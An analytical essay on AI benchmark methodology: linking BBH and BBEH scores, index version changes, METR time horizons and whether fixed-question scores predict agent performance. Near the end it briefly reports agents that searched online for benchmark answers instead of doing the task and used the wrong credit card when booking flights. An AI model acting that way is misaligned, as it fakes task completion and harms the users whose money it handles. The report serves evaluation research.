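Two indices that use the same formula can have different scales. Anthropic's version of the ECI, often called AECI, follows Epoch's method but adds internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. *Over eight months of progress in two* warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots this index over time alongside Anthropic's pretraining loss. This table compares the values given in 机器之心's news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) with Epoch's.

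| Model | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | 161.0 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 164 | 11 |

The difference between the two indexes isn't constant, so subtracting a fixed number won't convert one into the other. Someone who took Fable 5's score from Epoch and Fable 5.1's from Anthropic would see a gain of almost 14 points, when the gain is three points on one index and about five on the other. Comparisons between companies need care even within Anthropic's index, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

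Kaplan also considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. A company can measure loss on the same text for years without having to link scores, but loss leaves out everything that the later training adds. On OpenAI's published curve, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, while they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with o3's 149. Reasoning systems owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, so loss can't replace tests such as BBH and BBEH for comparing them.

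### Test equating and anchor models

Exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different versions of an exam. A simple form of test equating uses questions that appear in both versions. Suppose last year's students averaged 65 marks on the old version and this year's averaged 60 on the new one. If both groups averaged 14 on the 20 questions the versions share, the groups were probably equally able, and the new version is about five marks harder. The board can then add five marks to a typical score on the new version.

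AI testers can link scores from two versions of a benchmark by running the same models, called anchor models, on both, instead of including the same questions in both. A student who sits two versions of an exam may get tired or learn from the first, but taking one version doesn't change how a fixed model does on the other. Shared questions also have to stay secret for years, while anchor models only have to stay available. Open models are the safest choice because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

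Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested score linking on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which agents look for the best solution they can find. They treated one half of the benchmark as the old version and a harder half as the new one. Running only three reference agents on the new half linked scores from the two halves almost as well as rerunning every old model, with accuracy 1 to 3 points lower.

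Those 1 to 3 points are the error added by using three agents instead of all of them, and the link itself may have a larger error. The test was also favourable, because both halves came from one benchmark and had the same kind of task and scoring. But the test shows that a benchmark's makers can link a new version without rerunning dozens of old agents.

This made-up example shows how three anchor models could link two reasoning tests.

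| Anchor | Old test | New test | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 15% | 35 | 1.73 |
| B | 75% | 34% | 41 | 1.76 |
| C | 90% | 61% | 29 | 1.75 |

The gap in points varies, but the gap in log-odds is nearly constant at about 1.75. A later model that scores 80% on the new test has log-odds of 1.39, so its log-odds on the old test should be about 3.14, or 96%. If the three gaps in log-odds had differed a lot, a single adjustment wouldn't work, because the two tests would have different slopes or measure different abilities.

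Good anchor models for linking BBH and BBEH would be hard to find, because they should have middling scores on both tests. Gemma 3 27B is already close to BBH's ceiling but still scores low on BBEH. Weaker models are near BBEH's floor, and stronger ones are even closer to BBH's ceiling. A third test of intermediate difficulty could link the two, as other benchmarks do in Epoch's index.

The anchor models should come from several developers, and the tester should run them with the same settings throughout. The two Gemini models that Kazemi and colleagues used to make BBEH harder would be bad anchors, because the test may be harder for those two models than for others.

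### When the new version tests other skills

One could object that BBEH shouldn't be linked to BBH because it's a different test. It requires models to handle long inputs, find mistakes in someone else's reasoning and learn rules that conflict with habit. A lower score may therefore reflect a missing skill, not just harder questions.

The objection holds for equating in the strict sense, which requires two versions to test the same things so that it doesn't matter which one a student takes. Dong and colleagues cite the standard textbook, by Kolen and Brennan (2014), whose title lists equating separately from linking, the broader term. BBH and BBEH clearly fail the strict requirement, and no formula can convert a score for spotting translation errors into one for solving puzzles about little-known languages.

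A looser link can still be useful. American universities use tables to compare scores on the SAT and the ACT, two admissions tests with different content. These tables estimate how a typical student with a given score on one test would do on the other, but they can be quite wrong for an individual. A BBH–BBEH table would have the same limits. It could help place an old model in a long-term trend, but it would be a bad way to choose between two models with similar scores.

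Testers can check whether even a loose link works by calculating it separately for general-purpose models and reasoning systems. If the two types have very different BBEH scores at the same BBH score, a single conversion would be misleading. This seems likely, since o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o on BBEH varied so much from task to task.

Linking individual tasks would probably be better. Following objects through a series of swaps takes much the same skill in both versions, so linking those two tasks makes sense, but the translation and language-puzzle tasks should stay separate. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a 2026 method that examines benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure, could help decide which tasks to link.

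Nobody seems to have published such a link for BBH and BBEH. The closest work on reasoning tests is in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* combines results on individual questions from four problem sets, ranging from MATH Level 5 to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and adds results from the MathArena site. Because these tests all cover mathematics, a single difficulty scale is a more reasonable assumption for them than for BBH and BBEH, which mix tasks on counting, sarcasm and sport. Until someone links BBH and BBEH, a chart that covers both should show two separate lines and include both scores for any model tested on both.

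## Deciding which version to report while both are in use

BBEH appeared in February 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on BBH. Twenty months later, researchers were still publishing new work that used BBH. This is the versioning lag, the period when people keep publishing and comparing results on an old version even though a successor exists.

Continuing to report BBH can be reasonable, because it may be a better test than BBEH for a small model, but it may be a poor test for a method built on a leading model.

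### Why people still use BBH

According to Kazemi and colleagues, BBH had disappeared from the latest model reports by early 2025, though Google DeepMind's 2025 report on the smaller Gemma 3 models gives scores on both BBH and BBEH. Research papers have also kept using BBH.

Some of them study small models. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares ways of adapting a model to a task from a few solved examples, using Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. BBH scores still had plenty of room to improve in this setting. Even the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 76.6% with about 150 solved examples available for most tasks.

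Others need answers from many models. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (October 2026) uses existing BBH answers from 46 models with 0.36 to 123 billion parameters. Because it treats models as classifiers, it also needs questions with a few fixed labels, so it uses the 1,865 questions in BBH's eight two-option tasks. BBEH would have been a poor substitute because its designers made guessing less effective, and random answers score at most 38% on any of its tasks.

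Comparison with earlier results is another good reason to report BBH. Kearns could analyse thousands of open models without running any of them, because a public leaderboard already had their BBH scores. Rivadeneira Quintero could check his setup against the leaderboard's score for the same model before he tested anything new.

BBH also suits base models, because its worked examples show them what an answer looks like. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored well below the ceiling even with these examples.

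Sometimes the reason for using BBH looks more like habit. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all 6,511 BBH questions and still describes them as designed to be beyond contemporary language models, which was true in 2022. A study of confidence needs wrong answers to check whether a model is less sure when it is wrong. A leading model gives few wrong answers on BBH, and some of those may be errors in the answer key.

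Other researchers have switched to BBEH. Tu and colleagues used it in September 2026 to test whether reasoning that a model had learned in one specialist field carried over to unfamiliar problems, and they reported the official harmonic mean. Finding out how common each choice is would require counting papers, but these examples show that authors working at the same time have good reasons to choose different versions.

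### Model cards that can't be compared

Research papers can be slow to drop an old test, while AI companies often change tests too quickly for anyone to compare their models. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents developers publish with new models, for the leading models of seven labs between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent results on a card were comparable with results for the same lab's previous leading model.

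Dong and colleagues counted two results as comparable only if four things matched:

- the benchmark, since scores on two different software-repair tests don't show which model is better at repairing software
- the version, since Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command-line terminal, has 89 tasks in version 2.1 and a harder set of 66 in version 4.0
- the subset, since a lab may run only some of the questions
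- the scaffold, since a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model

Testing on a subset of the questions can change a model's score substantially. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses 40 of the 70 questions in CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics problems. It left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that scores 72% on the remaining 40 and solves the other 30 would score 84% on the full set.

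The scaffold can also change along with the benchmark version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus 2 scaffold and version 4.0 with mini-swe-agent. If a model scores lower on version 4.0, the cause could be harder tasks, the different scaffold, or both.

A comparison can meet all four conditions and still be unfair, because many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on the current Artificial Analysis index, with the same tests and weights. A lab could therefore show a large gain that comes from extra reasoning.

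The one-third figure covers agent tests, and results on fixed questions may be easier to compare because they usually involve no scaffold. Dong and colleagues use the figure only to motivate their own proposal, and they note that turnover has many causes, including contamination. A lab is right to drop a contaminated test, but it can still run its previous flagship model on the replacement, which would restore the comparison with one extra run.

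Labs also drop tests that are far from solved. The last card for a flagship model that included a SWE-bench Verified score appeared in April 2026, when the ten best agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks.

### Small models at BBEH's floor

The best argument for keeping BBH is that BBEH is too hard for many small models. *ReSyn* trained a model of about seven billion parameters on generated reasoning problems and compared it with two trivial programs. One gives a random answer from the task's answer key, and the other always gives the task's most common answer.

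| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy on BBEH | about 11.3% | 14.29% |
| Tasks on which the model beat random answers | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| Tasks on which it beat the most common answer | 3 of 23 | 7 of 23 |

Even after training, the model did no better on 16 tasks than always giving the same answer. The original BBEH results from Kazemi and colleagues show a similar floor effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5% or less on 12 of the 23 tasks, and zero on four of those. Its micro average was about 12%, only slightly above guessing, while its raw BBH score was roughly 54%, well above guessing.

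BBEH is still useful for small models despite a floor effect. With 4,520 questions, a three-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell what improved. In the runs by Seddik and Fard, Llama-3.1 8B would have gained nearly six points if it had always given a readable answer and been right as often as on the questions it did answer. That is twice the gain in *ReSyn*, without any better reasoning. Training that only taught a model to finish and state its answer could therefore appear to have improved its reasoning.

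Making agent tests harder can have the same effect. Dong and colleagues tried setting the pass mark on ALE-Bench at the contest winner's score. This separated the newer models better than the old mark did, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task.

The case for reporting BBH will weaken as small models improve. Gemma 4 12B already scores 53.0% on BBEH, far above the floor. Authors should therefore choose a version based on a model's score rather than its size.

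### Small gains at BBH's ceiling

Leading models score so high on BBH that it leaves little room to show improvement. For example, if a model scores 93% on BBH and 54% on BBEH, a new prompting method that removes a tenth of its errors on each test would raise its BBH score by 0.7 points and its BBEH score by 4.6 points.

| | Errors before | Errors removed | Gain | Gain that chance could easily produce |
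|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 456 | 46 | 0.7 points | up to about 0.9 points |
| BBEH | 2,079 | 208 | 4.6 points | up to about 2.1 points |

The last column treats the two runs as independent and uses the usual 95% threshold. The method's benefit would be clear on BBEH but could be mistaken for noise on BBH. A method is unlikely to remove the same share of errors on both tests, but the calculation shows how little room BBH leaves for measuring an improvement.

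A researcher could get a larger gain on BBH by using a weaker model. But the gain might not carry over to leading models, which make different mistakes.

New agent methods can also get credit for what their underlying model does alone. If an agent scores 95% on BBH and its model scores 93% without the scaffold, the scaffold added only two points. Those points might come from a Python tool that solves the algorithmic tasks, or from a final step that puts the answer in the right format. Neither would show that the agent plans better or recovers from its mistakes.

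Researchers who propose a new method should therefore report the model's score without the method, using the same questions, marking rule and effort setting. If the agent calls the model ten times per question, a fair comparison would give the model alone ten attempts and take its most common answer. Otherwise the method may seem better only because it used more computing power.

### When an index changes its tests

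BBH and BBEH have different names, but a composite index, which averages several benchmarks into one score, can keep its name while its contents change. Artificial Analysis has changed the contents of its Intelligence Index several times since late 2025 without renaming it. This table leaves out tests that the company only added.

| Version | Start | Tests removed or replaced | Top score at launch |
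|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 50 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | None, but new grading models | 63 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 53 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, AA-LCR, GDPval-AA, CritPt | 58 |

Version 4.2, also from September, removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Before version 4.0, the top score was 73, according to The Decoder. In a plot of the top scores without version numbers, AI would appear to get much worse in January, recover by August and then get worse again.

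The tests removed in January covered general knowledge, programming and competition mathematics. The mathematics test, AIME 2025, had joined the index only the previous August. The three new tests covered professional work (GDPval-AA), the tendency to make up facts (AA-Omniscience) and research physics (CritPt). Version 5 moved further towards agents, with tests of software work in real code repositories and of scientific research in a terminal. Questions that are private or have withheld answers now account for 60% of the index.

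In September 2026, Artificial Analysis explained that it had held back updates to its index to keep it stable through several major launches. It then brought some changes forward because leading models were improving so quickly.

Whether older models got new scores depended on the update. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis moved all its published results to version 4.1.1. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. For version 5.0.1 in November, it regraded every model on CritPt v2. Regrading takes fairly little work when it only means marking existing answers again, but a new benchmark requires new runs.

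Version 5.0 of the index added several new benchmarks at once. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, only the newest models were re-scored. Globaia could no longer use the index to show progress since 2023, so it switched to Epoch AI's. Cost may partly explain the limited re-scoring, since Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs $10.04 per task on the new version.

No fixed correction can convert scores from one version to another. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 points in August to 51 on Artificial Analysis's version 4.3 in September, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.0. The best model's lead over the best open model grew from three points to 12 between versions 4.3 and 5.0. Open models may have fallen behind in a month, or the new tests may just be harder for them.

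Artificial Analysis launched a separate measure for trends, the Progress Index, with version 5. The index uses an item response model to put models on one continuous scale, much as Epoch AI does. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page plots capability over time with the Progress Index and compares each lab's leading models with the Intelligence Index. Using separate measures is sensible because a good test for choosing among today's models has to change as they improve, while measuring a trend requires a stable scale.

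Artificial Analysis also has two practices that makers of any benchmark could copy. When it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because of saturation, it promised to keep running the test on new models and publishing the results. When it revised AA-Omniscience, it reported how much scores had changed. They fell by two points on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further than most. Subtracting two points from every old score would have been too much for the typical model.

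Anyone who copies a score from such an index should copy the version number too. Raschka, who uses the index in an online gallery of model designs, names version 5.0 and explains which figure is the official total and which is his own summary.

### A rule for each reader

Epoch AI requires scores in its index to fall between 10% and 90% after correcting for guessing. The same range works as a rough rule for choosing between BBH and BBEH.

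| Model | BBH, corrected | BBEH, corrected | Version to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35% | 4% | BBH |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 84% | about 12% | Both |
| Gemma 4 31B | no score given here | 72% | BBEH |

The right version also depends on what the reader wants to find out.

| Reader | Version | What else to report or check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a leading model | BBEH | The previous flagship's score with the same settings |
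| Developer of a small or base model | Whichever gives a middling score | On BBEH, the share of missing answers and the score for always giving the most common answer |
| Author of a prompting or agent method | BBEH, plus BBH if older methods used it | The model's score without the method, with equal computing power |
| Researcher comparing with an older paper | BBH | The older paper's prompt and marking rule, and a rerun of one of its models |
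| Maker of a chart over time | Both, as separate lines | The version and test date for every point |
| Buyer choosing a model for an agent | BBEH | Scores on the relevant tasks, then a trial on the work itself |

The best models of late 2026 may also score above 90% on BBEH after the correction. If a leading model does, its developer needs a harder test.

While both versions are in use, developers should run them on every model that gets a middling score on each. These models are the most useful for statistically linking the two versions, and there will be fewer of them as models improve. Using BBEH Mini reduces the extra cost, but the full set is better for models that will serve as reference points. Developers should also save the outputs so that anyone who later finds a marking error can regrade them.

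The period of running both benchmarks should end at different times for different models. A developer can stop running BBH on its leading models once several of them score above 90% after the correction, but keep running it on small models until they score clearly above BBEH's floor. Before dropping BBH altogether, the developer should run BBEH on the last few models for which it published only a BBH score, while those models are still available.

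## Judging whether a fixed-question score predicts performance on long tasks

Suppose model A gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and model B 99.9% of the time. On a test of single steps, they would score less than one point apart. On a 100-step task where every step has to go right and errors are independent, A has a 37% chance of finishing and B has a 90% chance.

If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. That chance falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps for A (p = 0.99) and 693 for B (p = 0.999). Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

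| Correct per step | 100-step task | 500-step task | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | under 0.1% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 8% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

A test near its ceiling can easily hide such a difference. If A and B answered BBH questions with the same accuracies, A would get about 65 of the 6,511 wrong and B about 7. If the answer key were also wrong on 3% of the questions, they would score about 96% and 97%. Nobody could tell from those scores that A makes ten times as many mistakes as B. With the same accuracies on BBEH Mini, they would differ by about four questions.

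### Repaired errors and recurring errors

The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it, as in the login repair. Its success then depends on how often it leaves an error unrepaired. Suppose model C makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten, while model D makes an error on 0.5% of steps and repairs half. C leaves an unrepaired error on 0.1% of steps and D on 0.25%, so C reaches 50% success at 693 steps and D at 277. C could therefore handle tasks two and a half times as long, even though D would do better on fixed questions.

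Errors also cluster. If an agent gets 90% of steps right on one task in ten and makes no mistakes on the others, its average accuracy is 99% per step. But it would finish about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if each step had an independent 99% chance of being right. Clustering can also hurt performance, as when an agent builds on an early mistake and then makes more mistakes because of it.

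Results cluster strongly by task, so an agent that repeats a task often gets the same result each time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports how an agent based on GPT-5 did on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results.

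The formula could still be roughly right for a large set of tasks. Perhaps GPT-5 can always do some kinds of steps and never others. A longer task is then more likely to contain a step it can't do, so success falls with length, even though repeating any one task usually gives the same result. Retrying would help with the third of tasks that had mixed results, but not with those the agent always fails.

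### Getting easy questions right every time

Benchmarks usually score a model on its average accuracy, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone needs it to be right nearly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

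The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill with different details. At least three out of four people had to solve the original, and at least one of five AI models had to get it wrong in four tries.

The researchers ran 18 newer models six times on each question. To measure consistency, they calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right, then multiplied the results for the four questions in a family. One wrong answer in six lowers a model's score on that question from 100% to 33%, because only five of the 15 possible draws avoid it.

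The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to get all 16 tries in a family right. The last column of this table gives the prediction from the single-try score, assuming independent errors.

| Model | Single tries | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
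| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The formula greatly underestimates performance here because models tend to repeat their mistakes. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six tries. Still, small gaps widened a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Refusals explain a little of this, since they lowered Opus 5.5's consistency score by 4.4 points.

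Errors on different questions in a family were much closer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries at a question right 93.8% of the time. If its errors on a family's four questions were independent, it would get all 16 tries right 77.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 80.5%. A long task consists mostly of different steps, so this result is probably more relevant to agents than the repeated mistakes on one question. It suggests the formula may be a reasonable first guess for errors that an agent doesn't repair.

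Humanity's First Exam can't show how often agents fail at real work. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that AI models had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than on typical easy questions. They also gave the models no tools or feedback. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little for an agent that works only with text. On the text-only question families, the top nine models got all 16 tries right 83% to 97% of the time.

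Consistency also depends on how much a model reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right in 35.3% of cases at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, although it solved nearly every family at least once at both settings. A consistency score measured at maximum effort may therefore greatly overstate how consistent an agent will be at lower effort.

A tester can measure consistency on BBEH in the same way. Running BBEH Mini six times takes 2,760 answers, fewer than running the full set once. The tester should count how many questions the model always gets right, how many it sometimes gets right and how many it never gets right. Two models with the same average score may have very different counts.

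### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

None of these tests includes long tasks. METR measures performance on long tasks directly by estimating an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks METR has to rely on an estimate.
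2. An agent tries each task six times, and a program usually checks whether it succeeded. METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

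where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 2 to the power of 1.39/β.

For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about two hours. This table compares its curve with the formula for independent errors, assuming the number of steps is proportional to human time.

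| Length of task for a person | Logistic curve | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two curves are close for tasks of up to about eight hours and then separate. On METR's curve, an agent still succeeds on some very long tasks, which is plausible if errors cluster or the agent repairs them. Only a test with many long tasks could show which curve is right.

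An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Adding up short tasks doesn't make a long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, the 6,511 BBH questions together are still a test of short tasks, however long they take to answer.

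Buyers would often prefer to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Fixed questions may help, because a tester can run thousands of short ones cheaply.

### Where METR's tasks run out

The 50% horizons of leading models rose from about two hours to at least 16 in less than a year. METR gives 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which it added in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May 2026.

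These numbers become less certain as they rise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, and noted that the latest models already failed relatively few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Agent tests can therefore reach a ceiling as BBH did, which again makes the best models the hardest to compare.

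The analysis affects the result more when models are near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, and the larger task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR published new results on longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

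In the November update, the models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't guarantee good results on work that a program can't check, just as o3-mini's gains on BBEH didn't extend to humor.

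In an outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. He found that tasks that take humans two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

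The other analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about five to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks would count as longer.

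### Fixed-question and agent scores rise together

Models that do well on short questions usually do well on long tasks too, despite these differences. Google DeepMind reports scores for six Gemma models on BBEH and on Tau2, in which agents use tools to handle customer-service requests.

| Model | BBEH | Tau2 | Tau2 predicted from the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% | 76.9% | 87% |
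| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.8% | 68.2% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% | 69.0% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1% | 42.2% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% | 24.5% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no thinking | 19.3% | 16.2% | 27% |

The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.97. The last column comes from predicting each model's Tau2 score with a straight line fitted to the other five models. The predictions are off by 7.5 points on average and by 13 at worst. That is a good result for scores that range from 16% to 77%, and it doesn't require running the predicted model as an agent.

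This pattern probably extends beyond Gemma, because agents rely on some of the same abilities that fixed questions test. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues found that one main ability explained most of the variation in scores across a set of benchmarks that included agent tests.

Another argument for relying on fixed questions is that testing agents is expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or nearly $2 per run. Some agents cost much more. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists $1,351 for running Claude Opus 4.1 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. A buyer with 20 candidate models could reasonably use fixed-question scores to cut the list to three or four.

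Guo and colleagues object that leading models have nearly saturated the traditional tests while agent tests still show large gaps in reliability. This doesn't show that the two kinds of test rank models differently, since an easy exam and a hard one can put students in the same order.

A weakness of the Gemma correlation is that many other tests would have worked just as well. Across the same six models, scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond have a correlation of 0.99 with Tau2, and so do scores on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Solving geometry problems is not an important part of customer service, so the Gemma correlation mostly reflects that some of these models are better than others at nearly everything. It is weak evidence that BBEH measures a skill agents need.

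The six models are also a small and favorable sample. They come from one developer, and five belong to the same generation. The oldest ran without thinking, which probably lowered its BBEH score and may have lowered its Tau2 score. Google DeepMind gave Gemma 4 built-in support for calling tools, so part of the rise on Tau2 may come from training for agent work. A developer that trained a model only on puzzles could raise the model's BBEH score without raising its Tau2 score.

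### Equal scores on questions, different results as agents

The correlation is much less useful for models that are close together. Gemma 4 26B A4B scores almost 12 points higher than Gemma 4 12B on BBEH but 0.8 points lower on Tau2. Choosing the model with the higher BBEH score would not yield a better customer-service agent, as measured by Tau2.

Models from different developers can differ more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) compares Gemma 4 31B with Qwen3.5 27B, an open Chinese model of similar size.

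| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 86% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23% | 22% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76% | 76% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43% | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (work in a terminal) | 36% | 33% |
| Intelligence Index, overall | 39 | 42 |

Gemma ties or leads on every test in the table but is three points behind overall. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap mainly to Gemma's weaker performance as an agent. Readers could not have predicted the gap from the science and instruction-following scores.

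Gemma trails Qwen on average across the tests that count as agentic in this index, but it leads on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test for agents that Artificial Analysis groups with the non-agentic tests. Qwen also wrote about two and a half times as much output, which may explain part of its lead.

The gap is larger between two related models that use only part of their network for each token. Qwen3.5 35B A3B scores 44 on the company's Agentic Index, while Gemma 4 26B A4B scores 32. But Qwen also leads by six points overall, so the two are not a clear example of models with equal fixed-question scores.

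Agent tests don't always rank models in the same order either. On Princeton University's leaderboard, o3 scores 38.8% on AssistantBench, a test of web research, while the newer GPT-5 scores 35.2%. But GPT-5 has the highest score on Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. Such small gaps may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to expect any single score to rank closely matched models correctly for every kind of work.

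Differences in scaffold also make prediction harder. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on the nine agent benchmarks they used and found only two with results for at least four of their models on the same scaffold. A study that correlates published agent scores with BBEH scores would therefore mix differences between models with differences between scaffolds. The effect can be large, as when a new scaffold and corrected grading led the Princeton team to declare CORE-Bench solved.

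Settings that help on fixed questions may also fail to help agents. More reasoning made the models in Humanity's First Exam more consistent, but Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their agent comparisons. They tested models from 2025, so this may no longer hold. Even so, a buyer should compare agents' results at the effort setting they will use.

A success rate can also hide behavior that matters to a buyer. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read the logs of four benchmarks and found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. Others had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. The Princeton team has since paused its leaderboard to work on measuring reliability.

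### From benchmark tasks to real work

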